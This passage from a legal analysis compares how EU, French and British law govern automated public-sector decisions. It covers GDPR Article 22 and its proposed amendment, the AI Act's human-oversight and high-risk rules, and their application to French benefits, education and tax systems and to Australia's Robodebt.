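Under the Commission's version, France could keep the notice, the human appeal and the exclusion of sensitive data, because that version still requires a national law to protect the people affected. France could also keep the ban at the start of Article 47, since listing the only permitted cases has the same effect. But the French article refers to the contract and consent exceptions by their place in Article 22, so Parliament would have to update the reference if those exceptions moved to another paragraph.

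The change on contracts would apply in French law without a vote in the French parliament, because Article 47 takes that exception directly from the GDPR. It would mainly affect banks, insurers and employers. Some public services, such as a town's water supply, also deal with their users by contract, so a town could more easily justify letting a program handle disputed bills alone.

Another part of the package may affect authorities more. The GDPR lets anyone ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them and for an account of the logic behind solely automated decisions. The June text would let the organisation charge for a request, or refuse it, if the person's intent was abusive. One of its examples is a request deliberately intended to burden public authorities. This would give authorities some defence against mass requests written by chatbots. It could also give an authority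 that dislikes questions about its algorithm a new reason to refuse them, and the authority would be the first to judge the person's intent.

If part of the European right were lost, a claimant in France would still have the right to be told the rules of the algorithm, which dates from 2016 and does not come from the GDPR. But few authorities answered when researchers tried to use that right, so in practice it would only partly make up for the loss.

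### The British version

The United Kingdom has gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British copy of Article 22 with rules that have applied since February 2026. An organisation may now take significant decisions by automated processing alone on almost any legal ground, unless it uses sensitive data, which remains under restrictions close to the old ones. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. This resembles the French exemption for administrative decisions, but it also covers private companies, which in France still need a contract or consent. The British act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement" and lets the government specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, whereas French law has never defined human involvement. But if a minister set the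 standard low, a decision that a person approved without real review could count as human and fall outside the safeguards.

### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

Article 22 is about decisions, whoever or whatever takes them. The AI Act regulates AI systems, and is strictest on those it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, who develops such a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The system must enable the overseer to

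- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide in any particular case not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it.

These requirements apply in proportion to the circumstances. When a system uses faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance, at least two competent people must in principle confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

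Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. A public authority that builds its own system has the duties of both the builder and the user.

Neither article requires a person to assess every file. If Article 22 and national law allowed the automation, an authority could let a high-risk system issue decisions by itself while a trained official monitored the results and intervened in some of them. The AI Act therefore does not reverse the French choice of 2018. It mostly strengthens control over the program as a whole, though officials can also override individual results.

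The Polish employment offices would have met part of this standard, because their clerks could reject the computer's result. They would have had more trouble with Article 26, since a clerk who fears a supervisor's reaction has formal authority but cannot freely use it. The clerks also lacked time, which Article 14 does not mention. An inspector could argue that four minutes per file is too short for effective oversight, but could not cite a required minimum.

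Two other duties may be more useful to people affected by a decision. An organisation must tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, and in many cases must explain, if asked, what part the system played. Most French judges have held that a benefit claimant had no right to a notice about the algorithm because an official had established the debt, but the European duty to inform people clearly covers systems that only assist.

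### Which public decisions are high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists the high-risk uses. Several are at the centre of public administration:

- **Education.** Deciding access or admission, or assigning people to schools and universities at any level.
- **Benefits and public services.** Evaluating whether someone is eligible for essential assistance, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming it.
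- **Migration.** Helping authorities to examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, and related complaints.
- **Justice.** Helping a judge to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts.

A use on the list counts only if the program is an AI system. Under Recital 12, in the preamble, the definition should not cover systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Recitals are not binding as articles are, but courts use them to interpret the articles. The French income tax calculation is therefore almost certainly outside the Act, and so is Affelnet, which adds up points on a scale that officials wrote.

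Robodebt would also have fallen outside the Act. Reclaiming benefits is a listed use, but Robodebt did it by dividing a yearly income by 26. Its provider would not have had to design it for oversight, nor its deployer to appoint a trained overseer. The exclusion has a sensible reason, since people can read a rule they wrote themselves, while nobody may understand one that a program inferred from data. But a readable rule does little for the people affected if the authority keeps it secret, as the Australian department in effect did. French law is better on this point because its duty to disclose covers any algorithm, even a spreadsheet.

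A program with fixed thresholds, learned from past files and approved by officials, could probably decide alone under the 2018 ruling of the Conseil constitutionnel. It would probably still be an AI system under the AI Act, because its thresholds were not defined solely by people. Officials approved them, but a program found them.

It is less clear whether simple statistical models count as AI. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude some uses of logistic regression from the definition of AI, and the family benefits score appears to be a logistic regression, in which each characteristic multiplies the odds of an overpayment. The fund could argue that its score is not AI. Excluding the score would be a poor result, because it sorts millions of households by patterns that a program found in past checks.

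### The filter, and the treatment of tax

A listed AI system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm to people, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Article 6(3) lists four such cases: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves something a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decisions without replacing the human assessment, or does preparatory work. The preamble's examples include sorting incoming documents, detecting duplicate applications, polishing the language of a text and translating documents.

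Neither the family benefits fund nor France Travail could use the filter for its selection tool, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk and a fraud score is profiling. This holds even if they call the score "preparatory", as authorities tend to do. They could still argue that choosing whom to check is not evaluating eligibility or reclaiming a benefit, which is much the same dispute as whether selection is a decision under Article 22.

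The provider makes the first assessment and must document it before putting the system on the market. Regulators can challenge it later. A company that sells document software to prefectures has an interest in finding that its product only prepares files, because its customers would rather avoid the extra duties.

Tax authorities face lighter rules. Under recital 59, systems specifically intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as law enforcement systems, which Annex III covers, even if they look for tax evasion. No other heading in the annex covers tax. The data mining that the DGFiP uses to choose whom to audit is therefore not high-risk, even if it learns from past cases and profiles people.

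| System | AI under the Act? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax calculation | No | No |
| Affelnet | No | No |
| Tax audit selection by data mining | Yes, if it learns from past cases | No |
| Family benefits score | Probably | Probably, if it is AI |
| France Travail's decision tree | Yes | Probably |
| Guidance tool planned to succeed Parcoursup | Yes | Unclear, since it would advise pupils without assigning them |

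A household on the minimum income would thus have protection against a benefits score that a business owner would lack against a tax score. This difference is defensible because losing a month's benefit usually hurts more than opening one's accounts to an auditor. The defence is weaker for people on modest incomes, whom the DGFiP can select in the same way.

### Later dates

The EU separated the AI part of the Digital Omnibus from the data protection part and, according to SCL, adopted it on 29 June 2026. The AI part postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

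The delay also affects systems that authorities introduce before the high-risk rules take effect. Under the 2024 text, those rules generally apply to an older system only once its design changes significantly, but systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A program that an authority puts into service in 2027 and leaves largely unchanged could therefore run for about three years before Article 14 applied to it. The platform that will replace Parcoursup is due to open in 2028, too late for this transition period, so its designers would have to build in human oversight from the first day if its guidance tool counts as high-risk.
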